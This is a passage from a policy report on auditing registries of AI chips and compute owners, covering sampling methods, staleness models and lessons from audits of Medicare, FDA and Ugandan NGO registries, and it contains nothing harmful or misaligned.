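A regulator that merges these codes cannot separate them later. In 2007 Medicare's contractor sent the same explanation to 491 suppliers that had failed unannounced visits. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, each letter said that the supplier was either no longer at the address on file or not open on several attempts. The 491 therefore include both businesses that had left and businesses whose staff may have been out only briefly, and there is no way to tell from the total how many had never existed.

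"Access refused" has its own code because a refusal can be an offence even if the entry is true. Arizona's Medicaid agency, AHCCCS, warns health providers in *108 Site Visits* that they may lose their enrolment if they refuse an inspection. A refusal doesn't prove that the entry is fake, though. A company with 8,000 real chips might turn an inspector away to protect a customer's secrets, or because its own government told it to.

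### Evidence that separates a ghost from a stale entry

To tell a ghost from a stale entry, the auditor needs evidence of whether the entry was true when the company filed it or later. Suppose the electricity supplier's records for 12 Quarry Road show a load of several megawatts from March to August and almost nothing since. Large machines were probably there, and delivery notes or the chip maker's repair records could show whether they were Tarn Hill's. If the load never exceeded what a furniture warehouse needs for lighting, the 8,000 chips never ran there. But they might have arrived and never been unpacked, so the auditor would still want the delivery records before calling the entry a ghost.

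A site can also be partly real. If only 2,000 of the 8,000 listed chips ever arrived, the auditor should record the other 6,000 as never there, so that the error counts toward the national total even though the company and building are genuine.

The distinction affects the penalty because filing a false statement and failing to report a change are different breaches. Medicare's supplier standards, which the HHS Office of Inspector General reproduces, prohibit false statements on an application and separately require suppliers to report changes within 30 days. If an AI registry had the same rules and Tarn Hill sold its chips on 10 September, the entry would be stale on a reference date of 25 September, but the company would still have 15 days to report the sale. An auditor who called the entry a ghost would be wrongly accusing the company of filing a false statement.

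The code does not show intent, however. A smuggler who sells real servers and replaces them with replicas leaves a stale entry, while a careless clerk who registers a cancelled project creates a ghost. The smuggler deserves the heavier penalty. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, requires auditors to consider the cause of each misstatement, and fraud calls for a broader inquiry than error. A registry auditor should record what happened and leave the question of intent to an investigator.

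Sometimes the auditor can show that the chips are absent but not whether they were ever there. The entry is then certainly bad, but its type is unknown. The auditor should count it in the total of bad entries but not among the confirmed ghosts.

### What unresolved entries do to the estimate

Suppose an auditor traces 60 entries. Of these, 48 are confirmed, some with wrong details, 4 are ghosts, 3 are stale and 5 are unresolved. The ghost share in the sample is then somewhere between 4/60 (6.7 per cent), if none of the unresolved entries is a ghost, and 9/60 (15 per cent), if all 5 are. The share of entries that are either ghosts or stale is likewise between 7/60 (11.7 per cent) and 12/60 (20 per cent).

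Dropping the 5 unresolved entries and reporting 4/55, or 7.3 per cent, probably understates the share of ghosts. The figure is correct only if ghosts are as common among the unresolved entries as among the others, and they are probably more common, since a company that does not exist cannot answer letters or receive visitors.

The range from 6.7 to 15 per cent describes only the 60 entries in the sample. To estimate the range for the whole registry, the auditor also has to account for sampling error. A cautious range runs from the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for 4 ghosts to the upper end of the interval for 9, which is about 2 to 27 per cent for a large registry.

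Tracing more entries would reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling, but not the uncertainty that comes from unresolved entries. If the auditor traced 120 entries and the same proportions held, there would be 8 ghosts and 10 unresolved entries, and the ghost share in the sample would still lie between 6.7 and 15 per cent. If the auditor instead returned to the original 5 unresolved entries and settled 3 of them, finding 1 ghost and 2 genuine companies, the share would lie between 5/60 and 7/60, or 8.3 and 11.7 per cent. Once unresolved entries account for much of the uncertainty, a day spent on them usually reduces it more than a day spent on new entries.

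Whether the auditor needs to settle the 5 unresolved cases depends on the decision being made. PCAOB tells auditors to test whether counting the unexamined items as wrong would change the conclusion. If a regulator tolerates up to 20 per cent ghosts in the sample, the 5 cases do not matter, but if the limit is 10 per cent, the auditor has to look for other evidence. AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, is stricter and requires auditors to treat any item they cannot test as an error. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to trust a registry, but it would be a bad basis for penalties because it would punish companies for an auditor's lack of evidence.

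Some inspectors avoid the problem by replacing an entry they can't find with one they can. Suppose 40 of 400 entries are ghosts, and inspectors give up on 75 per cent of the ghosts they draw but only 10 per cent of the genuine entries. If they keep drawing replacements until they have 60 finished files, they are effectively sampling from 10 ghosts and 324 genuine entries. On average they will report a ghost share of 3 per cent when the true share is 10. Their report would also look excellent, because all 60 traces would be complete. Without replacement, the same inspectors would finish about 50 of their 60 traces, and their range for the ghost share would run from 2.5 to 19 per cent on average, which is wide but includes the true share. AUASB allows a replacement only when the test does not apply to the item. An auditor counting chips could replace a developer that declares none, but not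 a data centre that nobody can find.

### How quickly correct entries go stale

Even a registry with no ghost entries will contain some stale ones between renewals. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999) worked out how many stale entries to expect in a similar case, where a search engine keeps copies of web pages that change without warning.

Suppose that every registrant renews its entry once every T years, that each renewal makes the entry correct, and that correct entries then go out of date at random at a constant rate r. After a time t, a share e^(−rt) of the entries is still correct. Averaging this over the whole period from 0 to T gives (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT), so:

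average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

If correct entries go out of date at a rate of 10 per cent a year, r is 0.1, and the average stale share is about 4.8 per cent with yearly renewal and 9.4 per cent with renewal every two years. (The rate applies continuously to a shrinking number of correct entries, so 9.5 per cent have changed after a full year rather than 10.) For small values of rT, the average stale share is close to rT/2, because entries that change do so, on average, about halfway through the period.

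These are averages over the cycle. If all registrants renew on 1 January, no entries are stale that day and 9.5 per cent are stale by the end of December. An office could make its audit results look better by choosing a reference date in early January. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, the stale share stays near 4.8 per cent and the date matters much less.

Random visits keep addresses less current than regular renewal does. Cho and Garcia-Molina also give a formula for re-checks at random times. The average stale share is rT/(1 + rT), where T is now the average gap between checks. With one random re-check a year on average, this is 9.1 per cent, nearly twice the figure for regular renewal, because some entries go several years without a check. A registry therefore needs regular renewal to keep addresses current, as well as random visits to catch smugglers, who can't predict them.

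The formula also holds only if registrants correct their entries when they renew, and some will copy last year's answers instead. If a random half of all renewals correct nothing, the average stale share under yearly renewal eventually settles at about 13 per cent, which is worse than if every registrant renewed every two years and corrected their entry each time. Renewal does not remove ghost entries, because whoever invented Tarn Hill can renew it.

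Cho and Garcia-Molina found that re-checking fast-changing entries most often can make the list as a whole less accurate. For example, the office might have two re-checks a year to divide between a data centre whose entry changes about once a year and a reseller whose stock changes about 20 times a year. One re-check each keeps the data centre's entry correct 63 per cent of the time and the reseller's 5 per cent, an average of 34 per cent. Giving both re-checks to the data centre raises the average to 39 per cent, even though nobody ever corrects the reseller's entry. The reseller may well be the greater smuggling risk, so a regulator would not want to ignore it. A better remedy is to make resellers report each sale when it happens.

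Cho and Garcia-Molina checked their analysis against more than four months of data from 270 websites, and *Information Freshness in Cache Updating Systems* (2020) uses the same formula for stored copies of files. Data centres may not behave like web pages, because a bankruptcy or a new generation of chips could make many entries stale in the same month, and the formula assumes a constant rate. The 10 per cent rate is also invented, and an auditor would have to estimate the real one from repeated samples. The 3 stale entries among the 60 make up 5 per cent, which is close to the model's prediction for yearly renewal, but with so few cases the share in the whole registry could be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent.

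### After a failed trace

The office should visit again before it accuses anyone. CMS requires a second attempt on a different day if the business is closed but shows no obvious sign of having shut down. Suppose inspectors visit all 400 entries in a registry with 20 ghosts, recognise 70 per cent of the ghosts and wrongly fail 2 per cent of the genuine entries. After one round, the office flags 14 ghosts and about 8 genuine companies, so more than a third of the accusations are false. If it acts only when a second, independent visit also fails, it flags about 10 ghosts, four fewer than before, and probably no genuine companies. A different inspector should make the second visit in a different week, because a company closed for a fortnight's refurbishment could otherwise fail twice.

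The registrant should then have a chance to reply, and the office should decide in advance what evidence would reverse its finding. Medicare did not decide this in advance for its hearings in South Florida. Of the 491 suppliers that lost the right to bill Medicare, 243 had hearings, and hearing officers reinstated 222 of them, or 91 per cent. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the officers had no criteria for evidence and generally accepted leases, electricity bills and photographs as legitimate. One officer heard 54 cases and reinstated every supplier. Medicare later revoked the billing rights of 111 of the 222 again and inactivated another 37.

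The high rate of reinstatement could mean that the visits were unreliable or that the hearings were too lenient. The later revocations point mostly to lenient hearings. Inactivation is weaker evidence, since a supplier can become inactive by not submitting claims for a year. The other 74 suppliers still had their status in March 2008, and some of them may have been honest businesses that inspectors had wrongly failed.

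The watchdog recommended that the evidence fit the reason for the revocation. A lease does not disprove a finding that nobody was at the premises during business hours. If an inspector found no chips at Quarry Road, a photograph of servers would not help Tarn Hill unless it showed the place and date. A new inspection would not be enough either, because the company could have brought in other machines during the time allowed for its reply. Tarn Hill should have to show that the chips with the registered serial numbers were at Quarry Road on the reference date, for example with delivery records from the carrier and repair records from the manufacturer.

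If the reply is unsatisfactory, a stale entry needs a correction, perhaps with a fine for lateness, and a ghost entry needs suspension and an investigation. The office should also reconsider its sample. An office that assumed 2 per cent of entries were ghosts and then found 4 in a sample of 60 was probably wrong, because at that rate a sample of 60 would contain 4 or more only about 3 per cent of the time. The PCAOB expects auditors to revise their plans when they find more errors than they had assumed. The AUASB allows auditors to treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances and after further tests, which is a reason for officials not to dismiss the ghosts as isolated cases.

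If the office wants a better estimate, it should draw a new random sample of entries. It should also check every other entry filed by an agent who filed a ghost, but leave those results out of the estimate.

Removing a genuine registrant from a registry can do serious damage. Under the Medicare rules of 2008, a revocation took effect 15 days after the contractor mailed the notice, but a hearing and decision could take 105 days from the request. A supplier that appealed immediately could go about three months without Medicare payments before it was cleared. A data centre that lost its licence for three months would have to turn away its customers.

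BIS puts foreign companies it cannot check on its Unverified List, which restricts their access to US goods, and can later move them to the Entity List, where the restrictions are heavier. Under an October 2022 policy, a company can go on the Unverified List if its government has prevented a check for 60 days, and a further 60-day period follows, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022). Restrictions escalate whether the company or its government is at fault, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy*.

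The policy puts pressure on governments by penalising companies that may have done nothing wrong. It seems to have worked in China, where the government began to cooperate. International Trade Insights reports that BIS later removed 27 companies from the list after confirming that they were legitimate, and that a senior official credited the new policy. LexBlog reports that Russia's government did not cooperate and that BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List. The 27 removals show that an unresolved entry in an AI registry may be legitimate and shouldn't be treated as a ghost.

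Deleting a genuine entry also makes the registry less complete. If the office removes Tarn Hill by mistake and the chips keep running, no later sample of entries can reveal the omission. A suspended entry should therefore stay on the list, marked as suspended, and remain eligible for the next sample.

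## What field audits of other registries have found

When auditors tried to find the companies on other official lists, between about a tenth and three-quarters of the entries failed, depending on the list. Much of this spread arises because the auditors chose entries in different ways and defined failure differently. Among the main audits that produced a failure rate, only a US test of the food-plant registry used a probability sample.

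### Medical suppliers in South Florida

*South Florida Suppliers' Compliance with Medicare Standards* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2007) reports on surprise visits that US inspectors made in late 2006 to 1,581 suppliers of wheelchairs, hospital beds and other medical equipment in three South Florida counties. Florida had led the country in allegations against suppliers in late 2005 because of complaints in two of these counties. The inspector general's office started with every active supplier in ten lines of business, then removed large chains, suppliers under investigation and suppliers already losing their right to bill Medicare. Inspectors visited every supplier left on the list, so the results have no sampling error. However, they describe only those suppliers and can't give a national rate, because the visits covered an area with many complaints.

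A supplier failed if it was not at its address on file, or if inspectors found it locked or unstaffed on two different weekdays. If there was an "out to lunch" sign on the second visit, inspectors made a third. In total, 491 suppliers failed, or 31 per cent. The inspectors recorded the two kinds of failure separately, but the contractor's later letters did not distinguish between them. Only 98 suppliers, 6 per cent of the total, were not at their addresses, where inspectors found an empty unit or another business. The other 393 had premises but were closed or unstaffed. A further 216 were open but lacked posted hours, a sign or a listed telephone number.

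Some of the 393 may have been honest small shops. Those that posted their hours were open only 26 hours a week on average, and the first visit could fall at any time between nine and five on a weekday. A shop could therefore have been closed at the first visit because it kept short hours, and at the second because its owner was out. However, inspectors found 15 closed suppliers in one building and nine in another on the same street, which bad timing is unlikely to explain.

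Failure rates also varied widely. About 39 per cent of suppliers failed in Miami-Dade County, compared with about 17 per cent in the other two counties. About half failed in the catch-all category "medical supply company—other", compared with roughly one in ten of the rest. An auditor who had split the list into these groups before sampling would have learned far more from each visit.

Medicare's contractor was supposed to visit suppliers before they could bill and again every three years. In early 2006 it visited about 500 suppliers in the same counties outside this cycle and revoked the billing numbers of 286. Many of their premises were empty or housed another business. The HHS Office of Inspector General inferred that some suppliers might be setting up a shop for the scheduled visit and abandoning it afterwards. Missed inspections could also explain part of the problem, since the Government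 Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, had estimated in 2005 that the contractor skipped 605 required visits in Florida and three other states.

CMS revoked the billing rights of all 491 suppliers from January 2007, although hearing officers reinstated most of those that got a hearing. CMS commented that the inspectors' short checklist gave less support for a revocation on appeal than the contractor's usual one. But finishing the visits in a few weeks left suppliers little time to warn one another. A registry office could get both speed and stronger evidence by using a short checklist for first visits and a full one for a second visit to any site that fails. CMS also required every supplier in South Florida to apply again, and its contractor was to rate the fraud risk of each one that stayed.

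Visits outside South Florida found lower failure rates. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported that, of 169 suppliers outside Florida, 10 had no physical location and 6 were closed during their posted hours (9.5 per cent together). A regulator applying the South Florida rate would have expected about 52 failures instead of 16. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *OIG on medical supplier fraud* reports that in Los Angeles County, another known trouble spot, 13 per cent of 905 suppliers had no premises or were closed on repeated visits. As early as 1997, inspectors visiting independent diagnostic testing centres in Medicare found that 20 per cent were not at the location on file, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Miami Independent Diagnostic Testing Facilities' Compliance with Medicare Standards*.

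### Two tests of the US food registry

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a registry of plants that make, pack or store food for Americans. It uses the registry to warn plants in an emergency, and in the summer of 2006 it tested whether its warnings would reach them. The FDA's *Food Facility Registration Database Test Results* (2006) describes a random sample of 400 domestic and 400 foreign plants from the 300,840 in the registry. Staff e-mailed each plant, or phoned or faxed it if it had given no e-mail address, and asked the recipient to confirm that they were the plant's emergency contact or US agent.

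The FDA published its results as 95 per cent confidence intervals. For domestic plants, the contact details were right for 52 to 62 per cent of entries and wrong for 21 to 31 per cent. For another 13 to 22 per cent, the address or number worked but nobody confirmed who the contact was. Foreign plants had about the same share of wrong details (22 to 32 per cent) but more unconfirmed entries (25 to 35 per cent).

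About 26 per cent of the whole registry, or 79,000 entries, had wrong contact details, and about 25 per cent remained unresolved. These estimates weight the two groups by size and use the midpoint of each interval. Because the unresolved entries could be right or wrong, the true share of wrong entries could be anywhere from 26 to 51 per cent, even before accounting for sampling error.

The sample was good, but the check on each entry was weak. Someone who invented a factory and supplied a working email address could have confirmed the entry, while a real factory whose contact had resigned would have failed. The test was a fair measure of whether the FDA could reach people, which was its purpose, but not of how many plants existed. The FDA planned to follow up with the plants that had wrong details, ask trade associations and embassies to remind the others, and repeat the test the next year.

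The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Food Facility Registry* (2009) gives a lower figure for the domestic part of this test, 18.5 per cent. The difference may be because it describes a check of telephone numbers, fax numbers and e-mail addresses only, whereas the FDA also counted an entry as wrong if it named the wrong person. For its own audit, the Office started from food products rather than the registry. Its staff had bought 40 products, such as eggs, flour and bottled water, and tried to trace them back through the supply chain. From the companies they came across, they listed 141 plants that had to register. They reached managers at 130 by telephone and compared their answers with the registry.

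The registry held wrong information for 62 of the 130 plants (48 per cent). The most common errors were in the plant's own contact details (30 plants) and its emergency telephone number (26). Seven plants had registered more than once. The office warned that its results did not apply to food plants in general, so the rise from about 26 to 48 per cent doesn't show that the registry had got worse, especially as the interviewers also checked owners and parent companies.

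Because the staff started from food on the shelves, they could also find plants that were missing from the registry. Seven of the 130 were missing. Five had never registered, and two had not registered after a change of owner. In a later study that started from dietary supplements, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that 28 per cent of the companies it contacted had failed to register. Election observers check voter rolls in both directions. In a list-to-people test, they look for people whose names are on the roll. In a people-to-list test, they stop people in the street and look for their names on the roll. An AI regulator could likewise start from electricity contracts or chip deliveries and check whether the sites appear in the registry.

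The FDA broadly accepted the findings. It said it had added checks on data as plants enter it, and pointed to proposed legislation that would make plants register every year or two.

### Registered charities in Uganda

By December 2000, about 3,500 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had registered with Uganda's Ministry of Internal Affairs, roughly 1,700 of them in the capital, Kampala. Researchers tried to find the Kampala NGOs for a survey in 2002 and traced 451, about a quarter (Fafchamps and Owens, 2008, *The Determinants of Funding to African NGOs*).

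The team drew its random sample only after this search. It picked 100 of the 451 traced NGOs in Kampala and another 200 from checked lists in 14 randomly chosen districts, after replacing one district because it was unsafe. This was a sensible way to study how working NGOs raise money, but the 300 interviews cannot be used to estimate how many entries were bad, because the team had already removed every NGO it could not find. If it had drawn 100 NGOs straight from the Kampala register, it would have found about 27 of them.

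Not all of the roughly 1,250 missing NGOs were ghosts. Some had probably worked for a time and closed, or moved after the register's date. Others may have been too small to have an office or a telephone. Searchers had few other records to consult. *The Governance of Non-governmental Organizations in Uganda* (Barr, Fafchamps and Owens, 2005) reports that NGOs filed no income tax returns, few could produce coherent accounts and the government did little monitoring. Under the outcome codes for an AI registry, most of the missing NGOs would be classed as unresolved, so the ghost share could lie anywhere between almost nothing and 73 per cent.

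Fafchamps and Owens believe that many of the registered NGOs never existed in practice, and that people created them hoping for grants that never came. The Ugandan government was aware of the problem. Its plan for the survey, which the Global Poverty Research Group published, distinguished "phantoms", which did not exist, from "ghosts", which were dead or inactive. (For AI registries, the entry for a phantom is called a ghost entry, and the entry for a dead NGO would be called stale.) Uganda had decided in 2000 to build an NGO database and later introduced new rules for monitoring the sector.

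The problem may have persisted. *Uganda's NGO crisis*, a post on an internet forum, says that a later check found about 2,800 of 14,207 registered NGOs. It quotes the head of the NGO Bureau as saying of those that closed, "They only told the landlord." A forum post is weak evidence, but the account is plausible because an NGO that has run out of money has little reason to tell the registry it has closed.

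### Random selection of chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the most experience of choosing industrial sites at random across many countries. Governments declare their chemical plants to it, including thousands of ordinary plants that could be adapted to make weapons, and inspectors can visit only a small share each year. Under the method in OPCW (2011), a single random draw selects the plants, using a formula that gives a higher chance to those that matter more to the treaty.

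The draw also has to spread inspections across countries. Under OPCW guidelines, at least half of the countries with inspectable plants, and if possible 60 per cent, should receive an inspection each year, and none should go much longer than eight years without one. In 2022 the method met the first target but missed the second (OPCW, 2023). Such a rule tends to give a plant in a country with three plants a better chance of selection than a similar plant in a country with 300, so estimating a worldwide error rate would require weighting the results.

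If inspectors have already visited a plant site under another part of the treaty, the OPCW counts it as inspected for the purpose of the draw, which makes it less likely to be chosen. This saves effort and spares companies repeat visits, but it also lets operators know when the risk of another visit has fallen, a drawback already noted for chip inspections.

Drawing the sample is easier than completing it. Because of the pandemic, the OPCW carried out only 55 of the 169 inspections of this kind it had budgeted for in 2020, and 38 of 162 in 2021 (OPCW, 2022). Travel restrictions were stricter in some countries than in others, so the missed visits were not random and the completed ones may not represent the whole list. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if some governments turned its inspectors away.

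In its notes on selection, the OPCW judges the method by where inspections took place, so the notes give no failure rate to compare with those from Florida or Kampala. Sampling from declared plants also misses any country that has declared nothing. At the end of 2017, one of the treaty's 192 members had not submitted its first declaration, and inspectors could verify nothing there, according to OPCW (2018).

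### Fraud and neglect

The table sets the failure rates side by side.

| Entries checked | How the auditors chose them | Share that failed | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,581 medical suppliers, South Florida | All suppliers of ten types in counties with many complaints | 31% (6% had no premises) | These suppliers only |
| 905 medical suppliers, Los Angeles County | A county known for problems | 13% | These suppliers only |
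| 400 domestic food plants | At random | About 26%, with another 18% unresolved | Contact details in the whole domestic registry |
| 400 foreign food plants | At random | About 27%, with another 30% unresolved | Contact details in the whole foreign registry |
| 130 food plants | Through products bought in shops | 48% | These plants only |
| About 1,700 NGOs, Kampala | All NGOs registered there | About 73% not found | Kampala's register, but not the reasons |

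None of these percentages is a rate of fraud. The clearest evidence of neglect comes from the 130 food plants. Managers mostly said they had not updated the entry, had typed it wrongly, or had handed the job to a colleague who registered the plant a second time. Just over half did not know the rules, including 62 who were unaware that they had to report changes within 60 days.

Managers would be unlikely to confess to fraud over the telephone. More importantly, the HHS Office of Inspector General found every one of these plants through a real product or a real trading partner, so an invented plant had almost no chance of getting into the sample. The absence of invented plants among the 130 is therefore very weak evidence that the registry as a whole has none.

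In South Florida, some of the failures were certainly fraud. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, prosecutors indicted 18 people connected to 15 of the 222 suppliers that hearing officers had reinstated, and courts had convicted ten of those people by April 2008. That is 7 per cent of the reinstated suppliers, which is best read as a minimum because prosecutors need time and proof. The maximum is unknown. The 491 suppliers that failed had billed Medicare for almost $237 million in eleven months, but some of them were probably legitimate businesses. Stale entries could be fraudulent too, if the Office was right that some suppliers opened a shop for the inspector and then left.

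The Ugandan founders fit neither description well. Many may have meant to run a charity if they got a grant, and registering was a cheap way to prepare. They did not need to lie to register, and they had no reason to cancel when no money came.

These cases suggest that false entries are most common where being registered can bring in money. A Medicare supplier could send bills and a Ugandan NGO could apply for grants, but a food plant gained little from registering beyond obeying the law. This is only a hypothesis, because there are just three registries to compare and each was tested differently. A regulator can still ask of any new registry what a person could gain by filing a false entry.

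### Whether these rates apply to AI registries

Failure rates of 31 or 73 per cent are not a good forecast for a registry of chips or data centres. The three registries with failure rates were large and cheap to enter. Many of their members were small, and the inspectors in Florida had deliberately left out the big chains. An AI registry may list a few hundred organisations with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. A company like that has lawyers and lenders, so it cannot disappear with only its landlord knowing.

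The high cost of chips may not discourage false entries much, however, because a ghost entry doesn't require anyone to buy the equipment. Typing "8,000 chips" into a form is as easy as typing "80". A cross-check makes false entries harder to invent. If a registry accepts only serial numbers that a chip maker has reported, a fraudster must use the numbers of real chips, which have to be somewhere else. A registry without that check could be almost as easy to fill with false entries as the one in Kampala.

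Smugglers could also gain much more than the Florida suppliers did. Medicare approved about $97 million in payments to the 491 failed suppliers over eleven months, or roughly $200,000 each. Aarne and Grunewald's export-audit estimate implies a price of about $50,000 per AI chip, so four chips are worth about as much as Medicare approved for the average failed supplier. A smuggler with thousands of chips to hide can afford a better disguise than a locked shop. Ghost entries may therefore be rarer in an AI registry than in Florida but harder to recognise, and auditors should not assume that their visits will be as sensitive as those of inspectors who only had to try a door.

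The findings about neglect probably apply to registries of AI developers and compute owners better than the findings about fraud. The food plants were working businesses with managers and parent companies, and they still let their entries go out of date when staff or owners changed. Data centres change operators too, and they replace hardware far more often than a food plant changes its telephone number. Companies might take more care if they faced heavy fines or had a compliance department, but someone in the company still has to know that a sale or a move must be reported.

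Small chip resellers are probably the closest match to the Florida suppliers, since they can open with little more than a rented room and a website. Large data centres look more like the OPCW's chemical plants, which are expensive, fixed in place and hard to fake. A regulator should not average the failure rates of the two groups, because even within South Florida the rate differed almost fivefold between types of supplier.

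AI auditors also should not give every entry equal weight, as the auditors in Florida and Kampala did when they counted a tiny organisation the same as a large one. If a chip registry has 100 false entries for 80 chips each and one false entry for 80,000, the single entry accounts for ten times as many missing chips as the other 100. An audit report should therefore give the share of chips in bad entries as well as the share of bad entries. In a very small registry the percentage means little, because one ghost among 20 developers is 5 per cent, and the office can check all 20.

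Results from targeted checks in the AI field need the same caution as those from the Florida sweep. US export inspectors, for example, often choose buyers they suspect, so their failure rate would overstate the problem among all buyers. A failure rate measured in an AI registry would be better than any of these comparisons, but the chip registry is still a proposal, and New York's filing period has not ended.

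The first auditor of such a registry will have to choose a sample size without knowing roughly what share of entries are bad. Following the FDA test, a safe choice for a large registry is a random sample of 400. This gives a margin of no more than about five percentage points either way, whatever the true share of bad entries, and the FDA's published intervals all have roughly that margin. In a registry of only 400 entries, checking 197 gives the same margin. If that is too expensive, the office can start with 50 or 60 checks and use the result to decide how many more it needs.

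## Why statements by intermediaries can be unreliable

A registry office that cannot afford 400 visits could ask other businesses to vouch for its entries. Tarn Hill's reseller knows what it sold, the building's owner sees the machines every day, and an accounting firm would count them for a fee. These businesses are intermediaries between the registrant and the regulator, and their statements that an entry is true are called attestations. Attestations cost the office little and are often correct, but most intermediaries can confirm only part of what an entry claims, and the registrant is usually their customer.

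The table gives the usual position of each kind of intermediary, although contracts and national laws vary.

| Intermediary | What it can observe | Who usually pays it | What it risks by being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller or distributor | The order, the payment and the delivery address | The buyer | Export penalties if it knew of a diversion or ignored warning signs |
| Server maker | Serial numbers, repairs and whatever a customer shows its staff | The buyer, directly or through a reseller | Export penalties and a fall in its share price |
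| Host that rents out data-centre space | The machines in its building and the power they use, but not always who owns them | The compute owner | Penalties where a law makes it responsible, though honesty may cost it a large tenant |
| Cloud provider | Which accounts use which machines, but not always who is behind an account | The user | Penalties where a law requires it to identify customers |
| Law firm | Mainly the client's documents | The client | Professional discipline |
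| Company-formation agent | The name and papers of whoever orders the company | Whoever orders the company | Its licence, in places that require one |
| Hired auditor | Whatever it insists on seeing | Usually the company it audits | Its reputation and any accreditation |

No single intermediary can vouch for a whole registry entry. The reseller can confirm that it sold 8,000 chips to Tarn Hill, but not that the chips are still at Quarry Road. The host can confirm that about a thousand servers are running there, but not that Tarn Hill owns them. An office that uses attestations should therefore ask each intermediary only about what it knows first-hand.

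### Ignorance and copied documents

Many intermediaries make false statements because they don't know the truth. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, handle many AI chips and sell mostly to resellers rather than to the final customer. Most of these resellers are small firms scattered around the world. A distributor that names the final owner of a chip is probably repeating what a reseller told it.

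*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2012) tested how much company-formation agents find out about their clients. International standards call for agents to find out who really owns the companies they set up. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted a company but preferred to stay anonymous, and sent more than 7,400 e-mails to about 3,700 agents in 182 countries. Of the agents who replied, 48 per cent did not ask for properly certified identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity document at all.

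Reminding agents of the rules made them no more likely to ask for identification, even when the e-mail mentioned penalties. Offering them extra money to avoid the checks made them much less likely to ask. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than agents in rich countries such as the United States, so being based in a rich country is poor evidence that an agent is careful. The study counted e-mail replies rather than completed purchases, and some agents might have asked for a passport later. Even so, if an agent files Tarn Hill's entry without asking for identification, the entry only repeats the owner's name that the customer typed.

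An intermediary can also base its statement on the client's own documents. Suppose a law firm, an insurer and an auditor all confirm that Tarn Hill has 8,000 chips, but all three rely on a spreadsheet that Tarn Hill e-mailed to them. Their three confirmations amount to one piece of evidence. If each had counted the chips independently, with a 10 per cent chance of missing a shortfall, all three would miss it in about one case in a thousand, but if the spreadsheet is false, all three will be wrong. Signatories should therefore state on the attestation form how they know the figure. An answer such as "our engineer counted the servers on 1 March" is useful evidence, but "according to the client's inventory" adds nothing to the registry entry.

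### Payment by the company being checked

An auditor may know the truth and still have a reason not to report it. If Tarn Hill chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who reports a shortfall may lose the contract. Auditors can work out which reports will get them rehired, so they have this incentive even if nobody offers a bribe.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this effect among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

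Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers rechecked a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The engineers also measured emissions at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements in both groups.

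Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. Back-checks put the true figure at 59 per cent. In registry-audit terms, the auditors' visit sensitivity was at most 7/59, or about 12 per cent. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, a pattern that honest measurement would be unlikely to produce. A chip regulator that tolerates a mismatch of 2 per cent could look for the same pattern. If one auditor's counts are nearly always 1 or 2 per cent short, the auditor may be adjusting them.

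Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The difference remained when the researchers compared reports by auditors who worked under both systems, so incompetence was not the main cause of the old system's errors. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, and a regulator that copies only the cheapest part cannot count on the full effect.

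Hired auditors do sometimes refuse to vouch for a client. In October 2024 the accounting firm EY resigned in the middle of its audit of the server maker Super Micro, saying it could "no longer rely on management's and the Audit Committee's representations" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). Super Micro hired another firm the next month, and a special committee of one board member concluded that the facts did not support EY's decision. The audit covered financial accounts, not exports, but the case shows that a large firm may give up a fee to protect its reputation, and that a client can soon replace an auditor who objects.

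### Collusion

A colluding intermediary knows that an entry is false and helps hide that. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes charges against an executive of a Virginia company with a Beijing owner. US prosecutors accused him of helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. This is an accusation, but the method is plausible because whoever recruits the inspectors can also tell them what to conceal.

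Each cause of error needs a different remedy. Training might help an agent who doesn't know what to ask, but it would make a colluding auditor harder to catch. Paying auditors centrally removes their fear of losing a client, but a smuggler can still bribe them. A back-check by someone with no tie to the registrant or the intermediary can expose an error whatever its cause, so the office can start with a back-check and work out the cause afterwards.

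### What a seller has to know under US law

US export law gives sellers some reason to ask what resellers plan to do with their chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells their chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. The Export Administration Regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer this awareness if the seller deliberately disregarded or avoided the facts.

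BIS guidance applies this definition to everyday sales. A "red flag", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs, obliges the seller to ask questions. Sellers also must not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips. If Tarn Hill orders 8,000 chips for a building with enough power for 500, a seller that notices this must ask about it. Telling its engineers never to ask about power would be self-blinding.

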